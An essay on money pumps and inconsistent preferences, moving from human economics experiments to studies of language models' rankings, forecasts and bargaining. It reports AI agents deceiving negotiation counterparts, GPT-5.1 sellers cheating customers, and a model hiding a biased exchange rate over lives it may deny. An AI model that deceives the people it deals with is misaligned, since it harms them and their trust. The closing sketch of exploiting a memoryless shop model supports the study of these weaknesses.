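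AI Impacts argues that consistency depends on an agent's actual preferences, and not only on what an observer could read into its behaviour. This is a reply to the objection that any behaviour fits some utility function over histories, so there may be nothing to correct. Suppose an assistant program agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with added morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. These choices could fit its preferences if it enjoys talking to the gym's sales program. But if it wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

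Two couples may be sitting in parked cars, one because they like it there and the other because they can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument and drive off. AI Impacts expects an agent that resolves its inconsistencies in this way to end up close to where it started. An agent that pays anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a price of about twelve, and is unlikely to come to prefer its exact past sequence of trades.

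This is a good reply to the objection, but it doesn't show how strong the pressure is. People still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts notes that machines might change much faster, and that some inconsistency may have helped people, since hypocrisy can be useful to social animals.

### Why a capable system might stay inconsistent

Bales examines a stronger claim, that AI systems as capable as people will act as if they maximise expected utility. The argument is that developers will work hard to make their systems competent, customers will abandon the worse ones, and AI will help to improve those that remain. If being open to money pumps makes a system less competent, these pressures should eventually remove the weakness.

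This argument has a gap because there is no money pump for continuity. Even if its conclusion were true, we could infer little about a system's behaviour without also knowing the system's goals. Bales also doubts that the effort would make a system fully immune to exploitation.

Companies face strong pressure to decide well, but many boards decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors rank three uses for a company's money.

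| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | dividend | hiring | advertising |
| Bob | hiring | advertising | dividend |
| Carol | advertising | dividend | hiring |

A three-member board votes two to one for hiring over advertising, for advertising over a dividend, and for a dividend over hiring. The board's preferences are circular even though each director's are consistent. Bales infers that either such cycles rarely do serious harm or the benefits of voting outweigh the harm. A board can also protect itself by refusing to reopen settled questions, in which case it would be avoiding losses by planning rather than tolerating them.

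Greater intelligence may not make agents more consistent either. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the axioms. A more intelligent agent notices more differences between its options and forms preferences about them, so more of its preferences can conflict.

Becoming consistent also takes effort that could go elsewhere. Developers of a share-trading system might reduce its losses more by improving its understanding of the market than by removing every cycle from its preferences. And an inconsistent agent may not want a consistent successor. Suppose Ines trains an assistant to order her pizza. To avoid her circular preferences, the assistant prefers onion to mushroom but otherwise shares her tastes. It will spend her money to change mushroom to onion, although she prefers mushroom. Whichever of her preferences the assistant reverses, it will sometimes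 pay for something she likes less. The student had the same trouble, since every correction seemed wrong to him.

Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation will probably push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that are common or where exploitation is a serious risk. A system might, for example, avoid the money pumps that people could run on it but remain vulnerable to others. This weaker claim is much more plausible, but it gives no reason to expect the system to follow one ranking in everything it does.

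### The cost of computing a consistent ranking

If thirty yes-or-no facts could affect the result of a choice, an expected utility calculation has to cover about a billion (2³⁰) circumstances. An agent that uses only ten of these facts has 1,024 circumstances to consider, but it ignores any difference the other twenty facts make.

Bales explains that an agent that always made the choices the calculation recommends would somehow have solved the same problem. So it doesn't help to say that the agent only acts as if it had calculated. A realistic agent can approximate the answer, or calculate carefully only in the situations it is most likely to meet.

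Looking for inconsistencies in past choices can also be expensive. The economists Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, studied households' shopping over 26 periods of four weeks. To find every possible cycle, one picks k of the 26 periods and arranges them in a circle, which can be done in (k − 1)! ways. Adding up all the lengths gives

Σ C(26, k) × (k − 1)! ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵, for k from 2 to 26,

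where C(26, k) is the number of ways to pick k periods. A computer that checked a billion cycles a second would need about 1.4 billion years. Fast methods can establish whether a household's choices contain any inconsistency at all, but they don't measure what each cycle would cost. An agent could therefore find out quite easily that it was inconsistent and still not know which inconsistency to fix first.

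### Money pumps in the laboratory

Preference reversals are common. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews the early experiments, which offered people a safe bet with a modest prize and a risky one with a large prize. In a 1971 experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic with real payoffs, people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one in 32% of cases, and did the opposite in only 5%. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the size of the prize and adjusting too little for the odds.

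In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by having some people play for real money. Choices of the safe bet conflicted with the prices 56% of the time among people who received a fixed $7, and 70% of the time among those who played for real money.

Other experimenters made inconsistency costly. In *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) ran laboratory experiments in which they traded against subjects' preference reversals. According to Braga, they looked at the total number of inconsistencies. Braga thinks the difference between the number of reversals in each direction matters more, because random slips would produce reversals in both directions.

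In the experiment in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990), participants whose choices between bets conflicted with the prices they put on them had to make a cycle of trades that lost money. They then faced the same bets again, and lost money again if their answers still conflicted. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that these participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and that they did so with new bets too.

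Loomes and colleagues describe a later study, by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren in 2003, in which the lesson carried over to imaginary gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mainly learned to put a lower price on the risky bet. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren found that explaining money pumps with made-up examples worked as well, without anyone losing real money.

These results support the idea that losses push people towards consistency, but only where the losses are as obvious as in the laboratory. Loomes and colleagues point out that people rarely meet an open money pump outside the laboratory, except in a confidence trick, and that they protect themselves with simple rules such as ignoring doorstep offers. The researchers therefore tested repeated markets in which nobody ran a pump. The gap between the prices people would pay and those they would accept shrank with experience,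 but preference reversals did not decline.

One reason is that a market penalises only some mistakes. Suppose a music stand is worth $50 to Marek, and he mistakenly bids $60 in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If someone else bids $70, he doesn't get the stand and his mistake costs him nothing. If the next-highest bid is $40, he pays $40 and still gets a bargain. He pays too much, and has a reason to bid less next time, only if the next-highest bid is between $50 and $60.

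People may also change their bids without learning anything about their own preferences. Loomes and colleagues describe evidence that bidders move towards prices they have already seen, even when those prices contain no useful information. In a 1996 experiment by Cox and Grether, reversals became less frequent over repeated auctions, but people's prices also followed earlier market prices. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have been imitation.

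Researchers still disagree about how much of the inconsistency lies in people's preferences. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalysed existing experiments and found that when people had an incentive to answer truthfully, stable preferences with random errors explained the data as well as any model could. Someone who makes such errors needs to take more care rather than change their preferences.

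But some cycles don't look like errors. For example, three lotteries might each pay one of three sums with equal chances: $2, $4 or $9; $1, $6 or $8; and $3, $5 or $7. Each of the first two has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the next, and the third has the same chance of paying more than the first. Anyone who always prefers the lottery that will probably pay more therefore has circular preferences. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around this paradox and found that cycles could be the most common pattern of choice, even after they considered explanations based on chance.

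### What a trader could take from shoppers

Echenique and colleagues studied households outside an experiment. Suppose Ines buys 4 packets of coffee and 3 of tea in March, when coffee costs €2 and tea €1. In April the prices are swapped, and she buys 3 packets of coffee and 4 of tea. She spends €11 each month, although the other month's basket would have cost €10. She seems to prefer each basket to the other.

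A trader could buy each basket for €10 in the month when it was cheap and sell it to her for €11 in the month when she wanted it. If x and x′ are her two baskets and p and p′ the prices she paid, his profit is

p · (x − x′) + p′ · (x′ − x) = €1 + €1 = €2,

or about 9% of the €22 she spent.

Echenique and colleagues applied this measure to two years of food purchases by 494 American households and found inconsistencies in 396 of them. The typical amount at stake was about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 on an average monthly bill of $213. Poorer, older, less educated and smaller households tended to have larger inconsistencies.

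Even these modest figures may overstate the problem. The data recorded shelf prices, but some shoppers had used coupons. Once Echenique and colleagues allowed for price errors of that size, none of the inconsistencies was large enough to rule out fully consistent preferences. Their test was likely to miss some real inconsistencies, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, only about 5% of the cases failed it. The size of the loss also depends on what we mean by consistency. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) distinguishes two notions of a money pump, each corresponding to a different notion of maximising utility.

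To collect the money, a trader would have to predict what a household would buy at each set of prices, buy the food when it was cheap, store it, and persuade the household to buy from him. Echenique and colleagues treat him as "a fictional character". Few real traders would do all this for $12.80, and a household that never meets one doesn't lose the money, so it can't learn from the loss.

### Contracts that profit from wrong predictions

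Firms can make much more from customers who misjudge their own future choices. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs for about three years. Members who paid a monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass for $100. On average, they paid the club about $1,400 over their membership, $600 more than they would have paid using passes.

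The members' predictions help explain this. They expected to go 9.5 times a month but went 4.2 times. At 9.5 visits, a $70 membership would have been a good deal, costing about $7.40 a visit. The monthly contract also renewed automatically until the member cancelled in person or in writing, and on average more than two full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract.

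A member might reasonably pay a flat fee because it is easier to make oneself go when each extra visit is free. But this doesn't explain why people predicted twice as many visits as they made, or why they kept paying after they stopped going. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that members were overconfident about their future self-control or efficiency, though pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings.

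The customers' loss came from a false prediction and didn't require circular preferences, so the clubs were not running a money pump. The clubs also needed to know much less than the trader with his baskets, because a club can offer everyone the same contract without knowing which customers will stop coming.

### How competition protects people

Economists have long argued that people with inconsistent preferences would lose all their money, or that such preferences must be rare because such losses are rare. Laibson (2018) gives a reason to doubt this in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*. If you wrongly believe that eating an apple will save your life, you might be willing to pay $10 million for one, but in a competitive market you will still get it at the ordinary price. But if you believe that only one farm's apples will save you, and the farmer knows it, the farmer could charge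 you enough to ruin you.

Laibson's main example concerns someone who always gives today full weight and every later day half weight. Suppose Marek is like this, and has $300 to spend on Friday, $200 on Saturday and $100 on Sunday. If f, s and u are the amounts in hundreds of dollars, he values them on Friday at

ln f + ½(ln s + ln u),

where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra dollar matters less than the last. He wrongly expects to care equally about Saturday and Sunday when Saturday comes. In fact, he will then value them at ln s + ½ ln u.

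| | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| One trader, first trade | $291 | $146 | $146 |
| One trader, second trade | $291 | $184 | $92 |
| Competing traders, first trade | $300 | $150 | $150 |
| Competing traders, second trade | $300 | $200 | $100 |

With only one trader, Marek accepts the first trade on Friday because it divides the weekend's money evenly. On Saturday he wants more money right away, so he accepts the second trade. He ends up with less to spend on each of the three days, and the trader has made $33. If traders compete, any trader who tries to keep a profit loses Marek's business to one who offers him slightly more, so he ends up where he started.

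If Marek could predict what he would want on Saturday, not even a single trader could exploit him. He would still favour the present, but he would not pay for an even split that he knew wouldn't last.

*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves a general version of this result. In a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they had, whatever they believe about their future behaviour. The theorem covers preferences that give each period its own value and add those values up. An earlier version (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) adds that sure losses become possible if trading is costly, but are plausible only when people are wrong about what they will do later.

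Competition therefore weakens the pressure to become consistent. If it protects people from sure losses, they can keep the same inconsistent preferences indefinitely, because they have no such losses to make them notice the inconsistency.

Competition among traders doesn't protect people from every loss. If Marek starts with $250, $200 and $150, competitive trading leaves him with $300, $200 and $100. No trader has made a profit, but judged by his own values on each of the three days, he would have been better off not trading.

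Competition can also fail to remove hidden charges. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide, and half the customers pay $90 in fees they didn't expect. The other half avoid the fees, but with effort they would pay $20 to be spared. Competing banks can then charge $55 for the account and break even, because the fees bring in an average of $45 per customer. The careless customers pay $145, while the careful ones spend $55 and $20 worth of effort. A new bank that charged $100 with no hidden fees, and warned everyone about such fees, would attract nobody, since customers who understood the warning would be better off staying with their old bank and avoiding its fees. Laibson calls this the curse of education.

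The gyms also had many competitors. Of the 97 Boston-area clubs DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed, 87 offered a monthly contract and 82 let people pay by the visit. A cheaper option was usually available, often at the same club, but people who expected to go twice a week had no reason to take it.

### When exploitation is likely

Marek's dealings with the parent who buys an hour of his time for $15 and sells him one for $25 meet all the conditions for lasting exploitation. The parent sees him every week, which matters because a single $10 profit would hardly be worth the effort of learning his habits. The parent also knows both prices. Marek doesn't see the loss because he keeps separate records, whereas the people in Chu and Chu's experiment saw their losses within minutes.

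He also has nobody else to buy help from. If another parent offered to help with his chores for $20, the first parent would have to match that price, and his weekly loss would fall to $5. If enough parents competed, the price of an hour's help could fall to $15 and the loss would disappear. Marek would still be willing to pay $25, but nobody could profit from that.

Bales notes that some forms of exploitation could be more likely against an AI system, because an adversary might get hold of its source code. The adversary could then look for inconsistencies without first watching the system trade.

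## What measurements on language models show

An adversary can look for a language model's inconsistencies without seeing its source code. A language model is a program that has learned to predict text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. Anyone can therefore ask it which of two things it prefers or how likely an event is.

A model could rank outcomes consistently when asked and then ignore the ranking in its work. It could also contradict itself every day and lose nothing, because nobody trades with it. The evidence about what models answer, what they do and what they lose therefore needs to be assessed separately.

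### Fitting a ranking to a model's answers

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested the preferences of 23 models, including GPT-4o. The researchers gave each model pairs of short descriptions from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and it had to reply with only A or B. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

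Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and its utility on any one occasion is a random draw from a normal distribution. The chance that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ turns the difference into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should pick x 76% of the time.

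Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios of outcomes formed a cycle. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its prizes. The fitted utilities imply exchange rates, some of them disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such a preference when asked directly. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator likewise puts an implicit price on lives.

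These results are good evidence that large models give fairly consistent answers. They give little support to step 3, the claim that an agent's ranking must be over world states, because the researchers asked only about states of the world. Those questions were unlikely to reveal whether a model had a preference for keeping its promises.

Forced choices can also hide preferential gaps. Suppose a model treats the Fabergé egg and the wedding album as Ines does. It always picks the egg and a dollar over the egg alone, but it picks at random between the album and either of them. The formula fits these choices almost perfectly if the average utilities are 1 for the egg, 1.1 for the egg and dollar, and 1 for the album, with spreads of 0.02, 0.02 and 3. These values predict that the model will pick the egg and dollar over the album 51% of the time, but they represent the gap as noise in the album's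 utility.

### Cycles that noise doesn't explain

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether a single ranking plus noise is enough to predict a model's preferences. It used seven open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might hit.

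Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If it has one ranking, A is further above C than above B, so the same amount of noise should upset that comparison less often. The model should therefore pick A over C at least 80% of the time. This condition is strong stochastic transitivity:

if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least ½, then P(A over C) ≥ the larger of the two.

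A model that picked A over C only 65% of the time would fall short by 15 percentage points. Chawla and colleagues averaged such shortfalls over all trios and calculated how large they would be by chance if the model had a single ranking. The observed shortfalls were significantly larger in nearly every case. They remained when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

Some trios formed cycles. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom the car should sacrifice, it usually picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

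The test rules out a single ranking with the same noise on every option. Mazeika and colleagues' formula gives each outcome its own spread, so it can produce shortfalls like the one with the album. But it can't produce the cycle about the athlete, because the outcome with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. The company board with three directors had circular preferences for a similar reason. On the car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers looked like a mixture of about five rankings, and people's answers like a mixture of two or three. Switching can't be the whole explanation, because the same method found only one ranking behind Gemma 4 31B's answers to the dilemmas, and those answers still broke the condition. Models also broke it when comparing cities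 and isotopes, where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's values, so some of the inconsistency is probably confusion.

The two studies are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles become rare in the largest models, and the seven models Chawla and colleagues studied are all fairly small. But an opponent can exploit a model even without a cycle if its ranking changes from one occasion to the next. The opponent can charge it a penny to swap A for B when it ranks B higher, and another penny to swap back when it ranks A higher.

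Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar weakness in choices between investments. The twelve models they tested, from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, ranked investments almost perfectly transitively. But changing an option's position in the menu, or adding a plainly worse third option, changed how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. This rarely changed the choice unless the model was close to indifferent. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, gives a better estimate of the underlying ranking, but it also hides an effect that an opponent could exploit by choosing the order.

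### Whether models act on their rankings

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These choices were still hypothetical, and the models gave up nothing to make them.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) studied the work produced by seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted a ranking for each model from its choices between policies and between saving the lives of different nationalities, religious groups and animal species. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

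Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would pay for an outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome near the top in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. Three other language models judged which piece was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised. The researchers then changed other parts of the prompt to see whether anything could affect quality.

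| Change to the prompt | Compared with | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high | an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| A plea to try hard | no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause for the sponsor | no sponsor | 40.5% |

The favoured outcomes did not reliably change the quality of the models' work, on average or for any model on any task. The models could have done better, because a plea for effort improved their work. What the sponsor would fund also had some effect, since the work was worse when the cause was harmful.

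This is strong evidence against reading a fitted ranking as a set of goals that drive everything a model does, but it doesn't show that the models are inconsistent. Ines would presumably translate a contract just as carefully whichever charity her client supported, because she is committed to doing the job well. A model trained to do each task well might behave the same way, and its ranking of outcomes would then be little help in predicting the quality of its work.

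### Betting against a model's forecasts

Probabilities are easier to check than preferences, because the laws of probability determine how the answers must fit together. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models:

- GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra
- Claude Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7
- Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama-4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2

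Each model received a share's last 60 daily returns and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall within a given range. Each question started a new session, so the model had no access to its other answers.

In one case the answers were 40% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise, and 81.67% for a small move in either direction. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the other two. Someone who could bet at these odds would buy a ticket that pays $100 on a small fall for $40 and another on a small rise for $38.33, then sell a $100 ticket on either for $81.67. If the move is small, he collects $100 and owes $100, and otherwise no ticket pays. He keeps $3.34 either way, about 1.1% of the tickets' $300 total face value.

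With 14 questions about each share, there are far too many possible sets of bets to check by hand. Andrews and Sarkar's computer program finds the best set by solving

largest guaranteed profit = max over b of [min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to event i, and bᵢ is the size of the bet on it, which is negative for a bet against. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum is the bettor's payoff in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the highest such payoff that any choice of bets can achieve. The result is zero exactly when the probabilities are consistent, and otherwise measures how far they are from consistent. In the example, raising the first two answers by 1.1 percentage points each and lowering the third by the same amount would make them consistent.

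The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the amount bet for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, but accuracy varied much less between models than consistency did. Consistency doesn't require accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by 150% tomorrow is perfectly consistent.

Andrews and Sarkar then added irrelevant remarks to the questions they put to GPT-OSS-120B, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. Most of these remarks made the answers significantly less consistent, and some raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The worst were a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and an expression of optimism. Adding a relevant news headline about the company also made the answers less consistent.

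Random variation wasn't the main cause of the inconsistency, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times the researchers asked. When they asked all 14 questions together, the inconsistency almost disappeared. This is much like narrow bracketing in people. The model seems able to make its answers consistent when it sees the questions together, but the person asking decides whether it does.

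Nobody could trade at the models' odds, and Andrews and Sarkar stress that their "profits" measure inconsistency and are not financial returns.

### One claim at two prices

Just as Ines and Marek each put two prices on an hour, a language model can assign two different probabilities to the same claim. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves that this can happen even if the model has learned to match its training text perfectly.

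Suppose half the text comes from an author who always asserts some claim, and half from one who always denies it. The first author writes formally 80% of the time and casually 20% of the time, and the second does the reverse. When the model meets a formal passage, the chance that the first author wrote it is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A perfect predictor therefore gives the claim a probability of 80% after a formal question and 20% after a casual one. A trader can ask casually and buy a ticket for 20 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, then ask formally and sell an identical ticket for 80 cents. The tickets cancel out whether or not the claim is true, so he keeps 60 cents. More training text or a bigger model wouldn't prevent this, because the predictions are already perfect.

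Dragonevskiy accepts that in the training text, a formal style is evidence about who is writing, so the model is not wrong to use it there. But when a user asks a question, the user chooses the style, and it carries no information about the claim. Training the model to predict text never rewards it for giving the same answer in both styles.

The proof shows how the inconsistency can arise, but not how much of it remains after developers train their models further, since that training could reward stable answers. Dragonevskiy measured the inconsistency in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The trader could make a guaranteed profit of up to 15% of the amount bet by comparing a model's answers across question formats, or its answers to a claim and the claim's negation.

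Dragonevskiy then trained models against a simulated trader, penalising them for every set of bets that would earn the trader a profit. This cut the profits from bets on a claim and its negation about a hundredfold, so simulated losses can make a model more consistent. But in half the runs the model's answers became uninformative. A model can avoid losing such bets by always answering 50%, which is useless as a forecast. Adding a training term that rewards well-founded probabilities solved this problem in the smaller models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, near-perfect consistency came with near-total confidence on most questions, so part of the improvement may have been overconfidence.

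### Losing through a change of mind

A system's forecasts can also be inconsistent over time. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) compares what a system predicts now with the average of what it expects to predict after the next piece of news. The two are equal if the system updates properly. If they differ, let D be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Reason and colleagues prove that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit of at most a fraction D/(1 + D) of the system's wealth.

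Suppose a forecasting program gives rain on Saturday a 75% chance. It also assigns a 50% chance to Friday's weather report raising that forecast to 90% and a 50% chance to the report lowering it to 10%. These average 50%, so D = 0.25 and the bound is 0.25/1.25 = 20%. If the program starts with $100, the bookmaker can take $20 in three trades, each at a price that is fair by the program's own probabilities.

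1. On Thursday, he sells it a ticket that pays $80 if it rains, for 75% of $80, which is $60.
2. He also buys its promise to pay him, on Friday, whatever such a ticket is then worth. That will be $72 or $8, so the program charges the average, $40. It now has $80.
3. On Friday, the program pays him the $72 or $8. He uses the money to buy a ticket from it that also pays $80 if it rains.

The program still has $80, and the two tickets cancel out on Saturday. The bookmaker can't make the trades any larger, because Reason and colleagues assume that the program must always be able to cover the largest possible payment on everything it has sold. With $80, it can cover an $80 ticket but nothing larger.

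The bound applies to any system that makes and updates predictions. In Reason and colleagues' experiments on choosing which data to collect, inconsistency often changed a system's choices, but how much this worsened the results depended mainly on how accurate its predictions were.

A system that follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, has a D of zero. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally broke this rule when they answered without reasoning first, but did far better when they could reason at length and run code. This kind of loss may therefore shrink as models improve, at least when they take the time to calculate.

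### Knowing what the other side wants

Step 4 of the argument is that others can model an agent and profit from it. Language models can often model an agent but fail to profit from it.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues had copies of Qwen3-235B-A22B bargain with each other over a car, and repeated the study with DeepSeek-R1. The buyer and seller had to agree on ten terms, including price, colour and warranty, and each had private weights for how much each term mattered. In some rounds, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The models' written reasoning shows that agents given this list identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly.

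Giving the list only to the seller lowered the seller's average score from 0.446 to 0.402 and raised the buyer's from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal. The seller used the list to offer the buyer what it wanted, without asking for enough in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Making both sides write down what they would give and what they wanted in exchange didn't make the deals more efficient.

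In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. The models haggled over groceries, and sometimes only one side knew the other's limit. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a buyer who didn't know the seller's limit got 70% of the gains from trade, while a seller who knew both limits got 29%, and the rest was lost when no deal was made. Informed agents often misled the other side, but this didn't help them. Uninformed agents opened with offers beyond the other side's real limit in about two thirds of trials, whereas informed agents opened more gently and conceded more, so ignorance worked rather like the obstinacy that Schelling recommends.

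An opponent can't rely on this weakness. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit, it bargained better but less honestly.

### Losses that an opponent collects

In other experiments, models lose to opponents through pressure, deception or weaker bargaining. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes sellers that beg for a higher price or insult the buyer. General-purpose models did badly as buyers against these tactics, and even GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, sometimes gained almost nothing. A buyer trained for bargaining still made a profit. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), copies of GPT-5.1 played sellers who knew what customers needed and customers who couldn't check, as in car repair. The sellers often cheated and got away with it because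 the customers looked mainly at the price. In both cases, the sellers could manipulate the buyers without needing a conflict in the buyers' preferences.

The clearest losses of real money come from Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings for a week in December 2025. The agents closed 186 deals, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. Sellers represented by Opus earned $2.68 more per item on average than those represented by Haiku, a weaker model, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The people with weaker agents didn't notice they were doing worse, as The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports. Nothing suggests that the weaker agents had inconsistent preferences.

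No well-known experiment seems to have had an opponent take money from a language model with a money pump or a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar, and Dragonevskiy, used a computer to calculate profits from the models' answers, whereas Lichtenstein's student had to make the trades and lost points. A comparable test would give a model a budget, offer it a series of swaps and let it refuse.

The result could depend heavily on what the model remembers. If it can see its earlier trades, it might notice the loss, or follow Thornley's policy of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. A model that starts each conversation afresh can't do either across conversations. If a shop used such a model and kept no shared record, a customer could sell to it in one conversation and buy from it in another, and neither conversation would contain both prices.
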